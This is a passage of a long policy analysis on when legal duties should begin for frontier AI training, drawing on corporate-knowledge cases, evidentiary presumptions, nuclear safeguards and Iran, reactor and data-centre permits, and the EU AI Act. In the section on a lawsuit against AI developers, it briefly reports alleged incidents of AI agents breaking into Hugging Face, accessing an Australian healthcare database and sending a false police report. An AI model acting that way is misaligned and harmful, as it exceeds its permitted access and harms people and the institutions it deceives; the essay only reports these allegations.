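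*Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995) is more useful for AI because it concerned a duty to notify. New Zealand law required anyone with a large holding in a listed company to disclose it as soon as they knew about it. Two senior investment managers used Meridian's funds to buy such a holding without telling its board. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that the company knew what the person with authority to buy the shares knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid the duty by having its directors pay little attention. An AI law could likewise treat a developer as knowing whatever the person who can authorise a training run knows.

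Sometimes the relevant knowledge is split among employees. One team may know how many chips the company has reserved and another how much data it will use, while nobody has calculated the total training compute. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount, and the bank failed to file the reports that the law required for large cash transactions. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction and approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew.

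Other judges distrust this idea. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court would not let the government prove a company's knowledge in a fraud case by adding together what different employees innocently knew. An AI law could avoid this dispute by requiring each developer to calculate its planned total and have a named officer sign the result.

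A company's plan may also be conditional, as when a board approves a very large run on the condition that smaller experiments succeed. Criminal courts sometimes count a conditional intention as intent. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a carjacker who had been prepared to harm the drivers only if they resisted. An AI rule could instead apply from a dated event, such as approval of the budget, regardless of any conditions the board attached.

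Some plaintiffs avoid part of the problem by suing the person in charge. The Florida Attorney General has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, development and safety policies.

### Leaders' warnings in court

A new case in California may show how much leaders' public statements can prove. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. They cite warnings by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze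 new models* (2026) reports that Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

The plaintiffs also rely on past events. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. It then alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

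The order the plaintiffs want would apply before any new model exists. They asked the court to bar each developer from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than the best it had on the day the suit was filed, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The order would also stop developers from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

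The warnings are good evidence that the companies' leaders knew about a risk. They are much weaker evidence of a plan to build any particular model, and they don't show a wish to do harm. But the plaintiffs may only need to prove knowledge. California's unfair competition law does not generally require proof of intent. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a public nuisance case about lead paint, a state appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. If the judge applies a similar rule to AI, the leaders' statements will help the plaintiffs meet it.

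Enforcing the order would be harder than proving knowledge. Nobody can measure whether a system is more capable than its predecessors until the developer has at least partly trained it. To stop a company from "developing" such a system, a court would have to act on evidence of the company's plans, and public warnings contain little such evidence.

Using warnings in this way also discourages people from giving them. An executive who privately agreed with Amodei but kept quiet would have given the plaintiffs nothing to quote. Calling for caution carries a legal risk too. Some chief executives have supported slower development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that in September 2026 another group of plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google on almost the opposite ground, accusing them of unlawfully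 coordinating to slow AI down.

Other courts may rule on similar requests first. Claims Journal reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that many lawyers are sceptical about suing before any disaster has happened.

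Plaintiffs quote public statements partly because they have little other evidence at the start of a case. They can usually demand a company's internal documents only after suing, and only if the case is not dismissed. Government agencies can often demand them earlier. Bot Mutiny relays an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, formally demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

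### Better evidence of a developer's plans

An authority with the power to demand documents could look at several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Board papers | People with authority approved the project | Directors may approve several options and pursue one |
| Compute budgets | How many chips a run will use, and for how long | Teams revise them often and can relabel a run |
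| Supplier contracts | The size, network and delivery date of a cluster | The same equipment can serve customers |
| Forecasts given to investors | Expected spending and products | Companies have reasons to exaggerate |
| Staff disclosures | What an ambiguous document or code name refers to | An employee may know only part of the plan |
| Leaders' public statements | General ambitions and awareness of risk | They rarely identify a particular run |

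For a rule based on training compute, a compute budget is more informative about a developer's purpose than a supplier contract, but it is private and easy to rewrite. The contract is much harder to falsify because the supplier holds a copy and expects payment. A regulator that compared the two could notice if a developer had reserved far more computing than its declared projects needed.

Forecasts for investors are becoming more useful as AI companies sell shares to the public. SpaceX did so in June 2026 (Cravath, *AI Industry Developments Newsletter*, 2026), and EconoTimes reported in November that Anthropic had set terms for an offering of about $64 billion. Securities law penalises misleading statements in offering documents, which gives companies a reason not to exaggerate or conceal their plans. But these documents describe a whole business, and a regulator could not tell from "we expect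 to spend heavily on training" when the next run will start.

Insiders can reveal the intent behind an act that looks innocent. Renshaw's plan came to light because another member of his circle told the campaign group Hope not Hate, and Lehnert's friend went to the police. In an AI company, someone who worked on a project could tell a regulator that a cluster nominally reserved for customers was really for a new model. The regulator should still check the claim against contracts or budgets, because a former employee may be mistaken or have a grievance.

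One of the prosecutors told Dinesson that terrorism suspects may manage physical evidence carefully to avoid detection. Similarly, once developers learn which documents regulators read, some will write blander board papers and hold more discussions by telephone. A duty to keep specified records would limit this, because a missing record would itself be a breach.

### Four ways to make proof easier

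If a regulator had to prove a developer's purpose in court before any duty applied, the training run might end before the case did. To avoid that delay, legislators could let officials infer purpose from what a company does, presume it when some quantity is large enough, require the developer to disprove it, or regulate the act regardless of purpose.

Inferring intent from a company's conduct requires the least new law. Officials look at everything the company has done and ask whether a frontier project is the best explanation, as juries do with circumstantial evidence. The burden of proof stays with the authority, so an honest developer doesn't have to do anything unless officials investigate it. But it can't easily predict when they will, because no fixed combination of acts is decisive. A cloud company with a large cluster and a research department might have to answer questions about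 projects it never planned. An evasive developer can divide the work among subsidiaries and suppliers so that each part has an innocent explanation, and it only needs to fool officials until it has trained the model. Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty where a treaty's rules depend on the purpose of an activity.

A presumption is quicker because the authority needs to prove only a quantity, such as a number of chips or a planned total of training compute. The law then presumes that the company has a frontier project unless the company shows otherwise. The EU's AI Act contains a rebuttable presumption based on training compute.

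American courts require a presumption to have some basis in fact, and the leading example is *Leary v. United States* (1969). In December 1965 Timothy Leary, a former Harvard psychologist and advocate of psychedelic drugs, drove from New York to the Mexican border. After Mexican officials refused him entry, American customs officers found marijuana in his car and on his daughter. One of the charges required proof that Leary knew someone had imported the drug illegally. The statute let jurors infer this from possession alone, unless the defendant explained the possession to their satisfaction.

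The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a presumption in a criminal case is unconstitutional unless the presumed fact is "more likely than not to flow from the proved fact". The justices examined the evidence about the marijuana trade in detail and accepted that most of the drug in the country came from abroad. Possession might therefore have been enough to presume that the marijuana was imported, but it was not enough to presume that the defendant knew this, because the evidence did not show that most people who possessed marijuana knew where theirs had come from.

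Likewise, owning many chips may show that a company can train a frontier model without showing that it plans to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 organisations control more than a given number of chips and 15 of them plan a frontier run. A presumption based on chips alone would be correct for only 25% of the 60 and would fail the *Leary* test. Suppose also that 18 of the 60 have reserved their chips for a single two-month job, and that 14 of those 18 plan a frontier run. A presumption requiring both facts would be correct for 78% of the organisations it covered, but would miss one of the 15 projects. The real numbers would change as chips became cheaper, so a legislature would need to collect evidence for its threshold and revise it.

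*Leary* concerned a criminal conviction, and courts have been more lenient towards presumptions in civil cases. In *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910), the Supreme Court required only "some rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed. It allowed Mississippi to presume that a railway company had been negligent when one of its trains injured someone. A presumption that only required a developer to file a notice would probably face this easier test, but a judge might be stricter if the developer's managers could go to prison.

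The burden a presumption puts on an honest developer depends mostly on how hard it is to rebut. Showing that a cluster serves customers might take a day if the regulator accepts ordinary business records, and months if it wants an outside audit. An evasive developer knows the threshold that triggers the presumption and can try to stay just below it, for example by splitting one training run into several.

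Legislators can shift the burden of proof without any threshold. Section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000, for example, applies to someone who possesses an article in circumstances that create a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose, and the accused has a defence if they prove that they had no such purpose. Section 118 softens this by requiring the prosecution to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt once the accused has produced enough evidence to raise the issue.

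Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of failing to take reasonably practicable precautions has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted this as compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer had chosen to run a business with such duties and knew better than the prosecution what precautions had been possible. Both reasons fit an AI developer, which has chosen an unusual business and holds the best evidence of its own plans.

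It is hard for a company to prove that it does not intend to do something. A small laboratory could use its accounts to show that it can't afford a frontier run. A cloud company would have a harder time, because the best proof of what its chips are doing may be its customers' confidential work. An evasive developer would produce a convincing plan to serve customers, and officials without inside knowledge could hardly contradict it. But the developer would then have made a false statement, which prosecutors might later find easier to prove than its original intent.

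The remaining option is to regulate the act regardless of its purpose. A developer would have to notify the authorities before starting any training run above a stated size. Such a rule can still refer to a plan. California's law, for instance, counts computing that a developer "intends to use", but this refers to a planned amount, so regulators don't have to examine the developer's motives. The rule also avoids the *Leary* problem, because the size of the run triggers the duty to notify and the law doesn't have to presume anything.

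This suits honest developers best, since they can work out in advance whether the rule applies. Some developers of harmless models will also have to file notices. A legislature that wanted to require permission would need better evidence of danger than the size of a training run. Broad wording would cause trouble even if the law required only a notice, because officials with far more potential cases than they can pursue will look for some other way to pick out the dangerous ones, as section 58 illustrates.

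A developer trying to evade oversight will split a training run into smaller ones, as people have long split cash payments to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he knew splitting the payments was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, although prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to avoid a report. An AI law would need a similar rule against splitting a run to stay below the threshold. Officials would then have to prove intent only against developers they accused of evasion, while other developers would only need to add up their planned computing.

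## How nuclear treaties and building permits define the first regulated step

Enriching uranium, building a nuclear reactor and building a data centre are, like training an AI model, usually lawful and can take years. Governments have had to choose which step in each first triggers a legal duty. The oldest of those choices date from the 1960s, so there is a record of how they worked and why officials changed them.

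### The ban on "manufacture"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise in Article II not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not define "manufacture". Article IV protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a country can go a long way towards a bomb with peaceful equipment. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it further for a weapon.

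While the treaty was under negotiation, other governments asked the United States what "manufacture" would cover. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the American answer to a Senate committee in July 1968. Kerr (2009) reprints it in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a report for the US Congress. Foster said the United States did not believe a comprehensive definition was possible, because one could imagine too many situations. He proposed judging an activity by its purpose instead. Facts indicating that the purpose "was the acquisition of a nuclear explosive device" would tend to show a breach.

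For example, he said that building an experimental or prototype device would count as manufacture, as would producing components that could only be relevant to such a device. Neither enriching uranium for a peaceful programme nor stockpiling fissionable material would in itself break Article II if done under safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out. Countries could also develop plutonium-fuelled power reactors under safeguards and study the properties of metallic plutonium. Foster added that safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle whether an activity was lawful.

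His single-purpose components resemble the Model Penal Code's materials "specially designed for unlawful use", and they make for an easy case. Between them and a safeguarded power programme lies a wide range of activities that only purpose can classify, and governments have argued about that range ever since. In 2005 the US State Department concluded that Iran was pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons, in violation of Article II. It said that such judgements had to take in all the facts, and it listed five signs of a breach:

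- undeclared nuclear facilities
- purchases that do not fit a civil programme, such as those made through front companies
- more security than a peaceful installation needs
- a pattern of safeguards violations that looks deliberate
- a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes but a lot of sense for weapons

Kerr notes that some experts do not think a country's apparent intentions can establish a violation of Article II. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton read Foster as permitting almost anything short of building a bomb if it was safeguarded and peaceful in intent. He called peaceful intent "impossible to determine in practice". That claim about intent goes too far, since a prototype bomb would be good evidence, but the evidence becomes conclusive only very late. The State Department's list would also need changes for AI, because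 a developer may put unusually heavy security around a data centre only to protect its model's weights from thieves, as regulators would want.

The treaty also has no procedure for deciding whether a member has violated it. In September 2005 the IAEA's board instead found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. Among other things, Iran had failed to report imports of uranium and had not given the agency design information for a centrifuge-testing facility and two laser laboratories. The finding rested on these omissions, so nobody had to prove that Iran wanted a bomb. The board also said that it lacked confidence in the programme's peaceful purpose, which was part of its argument for involving the UN Security Council, which later imposed sanctions.

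Reporting duties also have limits. The IAEA's authority depends on a link to nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, explained in 2005 that inspectors had no general mandate to look for computer studies of weapon design. A country could therefore do a good deal of the intellectual work towards a bomb without reaching the first step the agency was entitled to examine.

### From 180 days to the decision to build

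Each country's safeguards agreement sets out general principles, and a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, contains the details. Code 3.1 of that document sets when a country must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility. Under the 1976 version, a country had to send design information "normally" no later than 180 days before the facility was due to first receive nuclear material.

This was a reasonable place to put the line if the material was the only concern, since an enrichment plant cannot enrich anything without uranium. But a plant that will receive uranium in six months is nearly finished, and the IAEA found that six months was too little time to plan and prepare for safeguards, as Acton (2009) explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*.

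The agency changed the rule in the early 1990s. Under the new version, a country must send design information as soon as it decides to construct a facility or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first. The duty therefore begins before construction starts, when there may be little to report, and the country sends fuller information as the project moves through preliminary design, construction and commissioning. By 2009, according to Acton, every non-nuclear-weapon state with significant nuclear activities had agreed to the change.

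The earlier trigger, a decision, is harder to verify than the old one, the physical arrival of uranium. A decision may be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting, and the government that made it can dispute its date.

### Iran and the earlier rule

Iran agreed to the modified rule in February 2003, soon after outsiders discovered the enrichment plant it had been building secretly at Natanz. In March 2007 it told the IAEA it was going back to the 1976 version. On 21 September 2009 it told the agency about another enrichment plant, near the city of Qom.

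Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president, called the plant "perfectly legal". He may have been right if the 1976 version applied, because Iran then had until six months before the first uranium arrived to report the plant. Under the modified version, Iran should have reported it as soon as it decided to build it.

The dispute was then over whether Iran could choose which version of the rule to follow. Iran said that its parliament had never ratified the modified version. Acton replied that parliament had never ratified the original arrangements either, and that Iran had regularly accepted other changes to them without asking parliament. The IAEA pointed to Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, under which both sides must agree to any change. The United States also said that Iran had started building before March 2007, in which case Iran would have broken the modified rule while still accepting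 it.

ElBaradei confirmed on 30 September that Iran had violated its obligations. The IAEA's legal adviser had been more cautious that March, before the plant became known. Kerr reports that the adviser considered Iran's conduct since 2007 inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but found it "difficult to conclude" that the decision to stop applying the modified rule was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. Acton's reading of the text is more convincing, but putting the trigger in a subsidiary document gave Iran an argument it would not have had if the rule had been in the agreement itself.

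Iran resumed applying the modified rule under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped on 23 February 2021. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule. Iran has announced plans for several new reactors, and in November 2023 a vice-president said that excavation for one of them would start within days. The agency has not received early design information for any of them.

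Late notice of another enrichment plant left inspectors little time to visit before attacks began. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the same day the agency's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June, but the agency cancelled the visit when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that the Isfahan plant had also been attacked.

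Inspectors have still not seen the enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from 13 November in which the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not let the agency see the design plans either. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November.

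If Iran had reported the plant when it decided to build it, the IAEA would at least have had a location and some drawings before the war. It might have no better access today, because a notice requirement cannot force a country to admit inspectors. Besides concealment, Iran has another reason not to report, since two countries have bombed sites it had declared. AI developers would have a milder version of the same worry, because a register of planned training runs, with locations and dates, would be valuable to competitors and thieves. Developers are more likely to report honestly if the authority can keep the information secret.

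### When work on a reactor becomes construction

The US Atomic Energy Act requires a permit for the construction of a nuclear reactor but does not define "construction", just as the NPT does not define "manufacture". Congress left the definition to the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has changed what counts as construction several times. The Commission recounted this history when it revised the definition again (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007).

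| Year | Where the line stood | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Pouring foundations or installing any part of the permanent facility; excavation, roads and turbine buildings were exempt | To stop companies from building before they had a permit |
| 1968 | As before, but driving piles was now expressly exempt | Piling seemed close to preparing a site and would not affect the permit decision |
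| 1972 | Clearing land, excavating, or other substantial work that would harm the site's environment; turbine buildings also counted | A new law on environmental review |
| 1974 | As in 1972, but a company could seek permission for early work before it had the full permit | To let some work start sooner |
| 2007 | Piling, foundations and assembly for parts of the plant that matter to safety or security | To limit control to work connected with radiation or security |

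The commission's current definition of construction is in section 50.10 of its regulations, *License required; limited work authorization*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. Construction means driving piles, preparing the ground beneath the plant, placing backfill, concrete or permanent retaining walls in an excavation, installing foundations, and assembling or testing parts in their final place. These activities count only if they are for certain parts of the plant, including safety-related equipment, anything whose failure could disable that equipment or force an emergency shutdown, and the structures needed for fire protection, physical security and emergency response.

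A company needs no permit to explore and clear the site, excavate, put up fences, warehouses and offices, or build roads, railway spurs and transmission lines. It also needs none to buy components, or to make them somewhere other than their final position. A utility may therefore order a reactor vessel, which has hardly any other use, before it has permission to pour the concrete the vessel will stand on.

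A company that wants to start on piles and foundations before it has the full permit can apply for a *limited work authorisation* up to 18 months ahead of the rest of its application. It must provide a safety analysis for those parts of the plant, an environmental report, and a plan for undoing the work if the project fails. The commission can therefore approve a foundation before deciding whether the site is suitable for a reactor.

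The commission gave two main reasons for the 2007 change. One was that industry had asked for it. Companies said they needed to begin work unrelated to safety up to two years before what the rules had traditionally called construction, and that waiting for approval would add 18 months to some plants' schedules. The more important reason was that the commission had decided it could legally require permission only for work with a "reasonable nexus" to radiological safety or to national defence and security. It had extended its control to land clearing in 1972 because it thought the new environmental law required this, but courts had since held that the law obliged agencies to study environmental effects and gave them no new powers.

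This principle was difficult to apply to excavation. The commission at first proposed to regulate it, because past excavations had uncovered bad ground that forced design changes, and some had damaged the surrounding rock. The consumer group Public Citizen and an allied organisation agreed. Industry replied that the danger came from the ground itself, so it would be enough for companies to map the exposed rock and tell the commission when it could inspect it.

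The commission dropped excavation from the final rule, reasoning that an applicant would have to prove the ground suitable whether or not officials had supervised the digging. The rule still covered driving piles, altering the soil or rock in the hole, and placing any permanent structure there. In practice, a company can dig without permission but generally needs permission to cover the ground it has exposed. The commission did not need to control the exploratory work as long as the evidence would still be there when it made its decision.

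### Air permits for data centres

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is revising a similar threshold, partly to benefit AI companies. Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme, a company needs a permit before it may "begin actual construction" on a major new source of air pollution. A data centre's air pollution comes from its backup generators and, in some cases, from gas-fired power stations that developers build beside it.

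*Proposed Revisions to "Begin Actual Construction" Definition* (2026), by the environmental consultancy ALL4, dates the current definition to 1980. The definition prohibits work that is "permanent in nature" on an emissions unit, meaning the equipment that pollutes. It has never made clear how much of the surrounding building this covers. For instance, a generator needs a concrete pad, which is permanent but emits nothing.

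In September 2025 the EPA resolved such doubts in the builders' favour, issuing guidance that let companies start on parts of a project unrelated to emissions, such as cement pads (EPA 2025). The agency linked the change to data centres and the aim of making the United States the world's AI capital, and promised a formal rule.

The proposed rule followed on 13 May 2026. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) would change the definition of "begin actual construction" and add one for "pollutant-emitting activities". Waters's *EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns* (2026) includes foundations, wiring, piping and concrete pads in what a developer could build first. The law firm Sidley points out in *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) that the permit requirements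 for the polluting equipment itself would stay the same.

The public had until 29 June to comment on the EPA's proposed rule, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026). Waters could not confirm in mid-September that the rule was final. A month later, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) reported that some of the agency's permitting changes had taken effect as guidance while others were still proposals. A developer who builds early relying on guidance takes more risk than one who relies on a final rule, because an agency can withdraw guidance more easily.

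Like the 2007 reactor rule, the EPA's approach ties the permit to the part of the project that causes the harm. But Jones notes that changing the procedure can affect how much the public learns, and how easily residents can challenge a developer's assumptions, even if the pollution limits stay the same. Neighbours often learn that a project exists from its permit application, so a later application often means they find out later.

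### Money already spent

Opponents of both changes fear that officials will find it harder to refuse a project once the developer has spent a lot of money on it. Waters writes that early construction of data centres can shift the practical balance between developers, regulators and residents. Public Citizen and its ally told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that allowing early work would confirm to the public that licensing was a "sham".

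Kugler, a member of the commission's staff, gave the most detailed version. Kugler wrote that a power company could clear the land and build roads, cooling towers and transmission lines before it spoke to the commission, and that this work caused "probably 90 percent" of the environmental damage of building a plant. The environmental review would then start from the damaged site, so the site would compare well with any untouched alternative, and the company would in effect have chosen it alone. Kugler also asked who would clean up if the commission refused.

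The commission answered that companies did such work entirely at their own risk. It argued that an alternative site would need clearing too, so the damage already done gave the first site no great advantage, and that clearing did not change more important features such as earthquake risk or the number of people living nearby. The regulations also bar officials from considering the money a company has spent under a limited work authorisation. If the project then fails, the company must complete its plan for undoing that work within 18 months. The commission conceded that it had no power to make the plan cover work that had needed no authorisation.

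These protections are useful but incomplete. Suppose a plant would cost $10 billion and bring $9 billion in benefits, net of all the harm it does, so it isn't worth building. If the owner has already spent $3 billion on work with no other use, finishing the plant would cost another $7 billion and still bring $9 billion in benefits. An official who looks only at future costs and benefits will then approve it. Telling officials to ignore sunk costs, as economists recommend, doesn't help, because leaving out the $3 billion is what makes the plant look worthwhile. They would have to count the full $10 billion, as though the owner had not yet spent anything.

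The effect should be weaker when officials apply a fixed safety standard than when they weigh costs against benefits, as they do in environmental reviews. It also depends on what else the owner can do with the early work. If the owner in the example could sell that work for $2.5 billion, finishing the plant would cost $9.5 billion, including the lost sale, and the official should still refuse.

That makes sunk costs less of a problem for AI chips than for cooling towers. A developer whose training run is refused can use the cluster to serve customers or rent it out. Its research spending is harder to recover, and Denain and Wu's figures suggest that this spending usually exceeds the cost of the final run. The developer may also have promised investors a particular model by a set date. A regulator who first hears of the project when the developer applies to start the main run will therefore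 face some of the pressure that Kugler described.

### What an AI regulator could borrow, and what it could not

The IAEA moved its trigger earlier, while the American agencies have moved theirs, or want to move them, closer to the hazard. This difference makes sense because the IAEA wanted information, while the American agencies were controlling permission, and each month spent waiting for permission costs the builder money. Both records support starting notice and permission at different times for AI too. Notice could follow the modified Code 3.1, beginning when a company approves a plan for a frontier training run and adding detail as the plan develops.

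Iran's history is also a reason to prefer a duty to report specified facts over a ban that depends on purpose. Governments never agreed on whether Iran was "manufacturing" weapons, but they could show that it had imported uranium and built facilities without reporting them. Writers who want an AI treaty modelled on the NPT should copy its safeguards more closely than the ban in Article II.

Lists of what does and does not count as construction tell reactor builders whether they may pour concrete. But the American definition has gone through five versions in 47 years, even though reactor technology changes slowly. A list of regulated steps in AI development would go out of date much sooner, so legislators would have to let an agency revise it. The risk is that the agency will hear mostly from the companies it regulates. The 2007 revision of the reactor definition began with a letter from the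 nuclear industry's trade association, and ten of the thirteen comments on the proposal came from industry.

The compromise on excavation could also apply to the experiments developers run on small models before committing to a large one. Requiring permission for each experiment would be slow and cover a lot of harmless research. Developers could instead keep the results, as a reactor builder maps the exposed rock, and show them to officials when they apply to train the large model. A rule against deleting those results would serve the same purpose as the ban on pouring concrete over the rock.

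The comparison is weaker on location. Building a reactor takes years of conspicuous work on a particular site, but a frontier training run may need no new construction, because a company can use a cluster it built to serve customers. A trigger tied to building data centres would miss such a run and cover many data centres that never train a frontier model.

Nuclear inspectors also have a second chance to detect a concealed plant, because they keep accounts of the country's uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms itself. The agency has since lost track of this material, but it knows roughly how much is missing. No similar account is possible for a model, because a training run doesn't use up the chips and anyone who has the weights can copy them without reducing the original.

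A reactor builder has to submit a safety analysis before laying the foundations. Engineers know how concrete and steel behave, so they can calculate what an earthquake would do to a building that does not exist yet. An AI developer cannot calculate in the same way what an untrained model will be able to do. If a legislature required permission before pre-training, officials would have to decide mostly on what they can check in advance, such as the security of the data centre, the isolation of its network, and the developer's plans for testing the model and stopping the run. Some of these are difficult to improve once everything else depends on them.

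An inspector can visit a reactor site and see whether a company has removed the foundations, but can't be sure that a developer has deleted every copy of a partly trained model. It would be better to decide whether to allow the project before training begins. The developer could say in its application what it will use the cluster for if officials refuse, which would also make it easier for them to do so.

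## When obligations begin under AI laws in force

The European Union and three American states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable AI models. These laws require developers to supply information, publish safety plans and manage risks, but not to get permission before training. All of them use training compute to determine which developers are covered. The EU's AI Act and California's law already apply, while those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU can require notice before training starts, while the state duties begin no earlier than the training run.

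### The European Union

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that they do once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also designate a model that used less. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

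The Act does not specify how certain this knowledge has to be. The European Commission offers an interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), but it is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. They have two weeks to give notice if the estimate is above the threshold, and must keep monitoring their actual and expected computing use if it is below.

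According to the guidelines, a provider may have to give notice when it can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. This goes further than the Act's own wording. A company that thinks it will probably go ahead with a large run, but is waiting for experimental results, can foresee crossing the threshold without knowing that it will. If it were fined for not giving notice, it could reasonably argue that the Commission had read the Act too broadly.

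A company that makes its estimate the day before training starts could give notice almost two weeks into the run and still be on time, and it doesn't have to wait for a reply. But Article 52 doesn't mention the start of the run, so a company that settled its plans a year ahead may have to give notice that early. The Commission took a similar view when the duties first applied, on 2 August 2025. It expected companies that were still planning such a model for the EU market to notify it within two weeks. On this reading, Article 52 is close to the modified nuclear rule that requires countries to report a facility when they decide to build it.

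The notice can be short, but it must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a provider could reasonably report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that ends up using 1.04 × 10^25. It would still have to give notice once it realised that the model would exceed the threshold. The total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, and the compute used to generate private training data. It excludes failed experiments and research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, so most of the small runs that precede a large one don't count.

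The heavier duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks and protecting the model against theft, but it is less clear when they begin. The European Commission expects providers to carry them out throughout a model's lifecycle, which it considers to start with the large pre-training run. Yet its guidelines also say that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and the Commission's answers to common questions equate this with crossing the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The difference hardly matters for the largest models. At a steady rate, a 100-day run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP crosses the threshold on the fifth day. A 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would take more than 80 days to cross it, and the developer could argue for most of the run that it had no duty yet to protect the weights.

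When giving notice, a provider can try to rebut the legal presumption that its model is highly capable. The developer's purpose is irrelevant because the presumption concerns capability. The provider must offer evidence "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, such as benchmark results. Before training, it can offer only forecasts. Planned safeguards don't help, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. The duties continue while officials consider the arguments. If officials accept the arguments, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

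Some companies become providers without pre-training anything. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the company must also give notice.

### Models that nobody intends to sell

The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Taken literally, that exclusion would exempt every model until its release, but Article 52 requires notice of a model that *will* meet the threshold. The Commission avoids this conflict by considering the developer's plans, and its guidance refers to models trained "with a view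 to" placing them on the market.

The EU trigger therefore depends on the developer's commercial intentions as well as on what it knows about compute. A developer that honestly plans to keep a model to itself seems to have no duty to notify the Commission, however large the training run. If it later decides to sell the model, the Commission may not learn of the project until training is over.

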